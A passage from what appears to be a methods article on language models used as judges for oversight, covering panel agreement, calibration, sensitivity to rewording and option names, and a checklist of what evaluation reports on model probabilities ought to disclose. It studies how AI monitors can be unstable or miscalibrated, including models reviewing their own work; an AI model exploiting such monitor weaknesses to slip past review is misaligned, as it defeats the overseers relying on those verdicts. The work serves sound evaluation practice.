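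Another option is to ask several different models. In *Jagged Judges*, agreement among a panel of models was the best inexpensive predictor of which verdicts would change under challenge. This measures instability rather than error, though, and models that share a mistake will agree on it.

### What an evaluation report should disclose

Papers rarely report enough to tell which of these uses a model's probabilities can support. Of the 27 papers in Tang and Zheng's review that evaluated a model, only one tested whether changing the names of the options changed the decisions. Calibration was measured in 13 of the 17 papers that used the probabilities or described them as calibrated and had methods clear enough to judge. Tang and Zheng propose a checklist of 14 items, including the exact model version, the date of the test, and thresholds chosen on separate data. The checklist covers option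 names and rewording in general but doesn't specifically list asking the opposite question.

A report on probabilities meant for oversight should add the following:

- The full text of the question and its opposite, with the names, definitions and order of the options, and a statement of which outcome "yes" stands for.
- How the evaluator obtained the probability, the reasoning setting, and, for token probabilities, the total for the permitted answers under each wording.
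- The mean signed and absolute gaps, the noise floor, and the share of cases in which the two wordings lead to different decisions at the intended threshold.
- Accuracy, AUROC and calibration for each wording separately, with the number of labelled violations and not just the number of cases.
- The costs or review budget behind the threshold, the cases used to tune it, and its results on cases from the intended setting.
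- Whether the model was reviewing its own work, and whether it did so in the same conversation.

If the evaluator tested only one wording, the report should say so and limit its conclusions to that wording.
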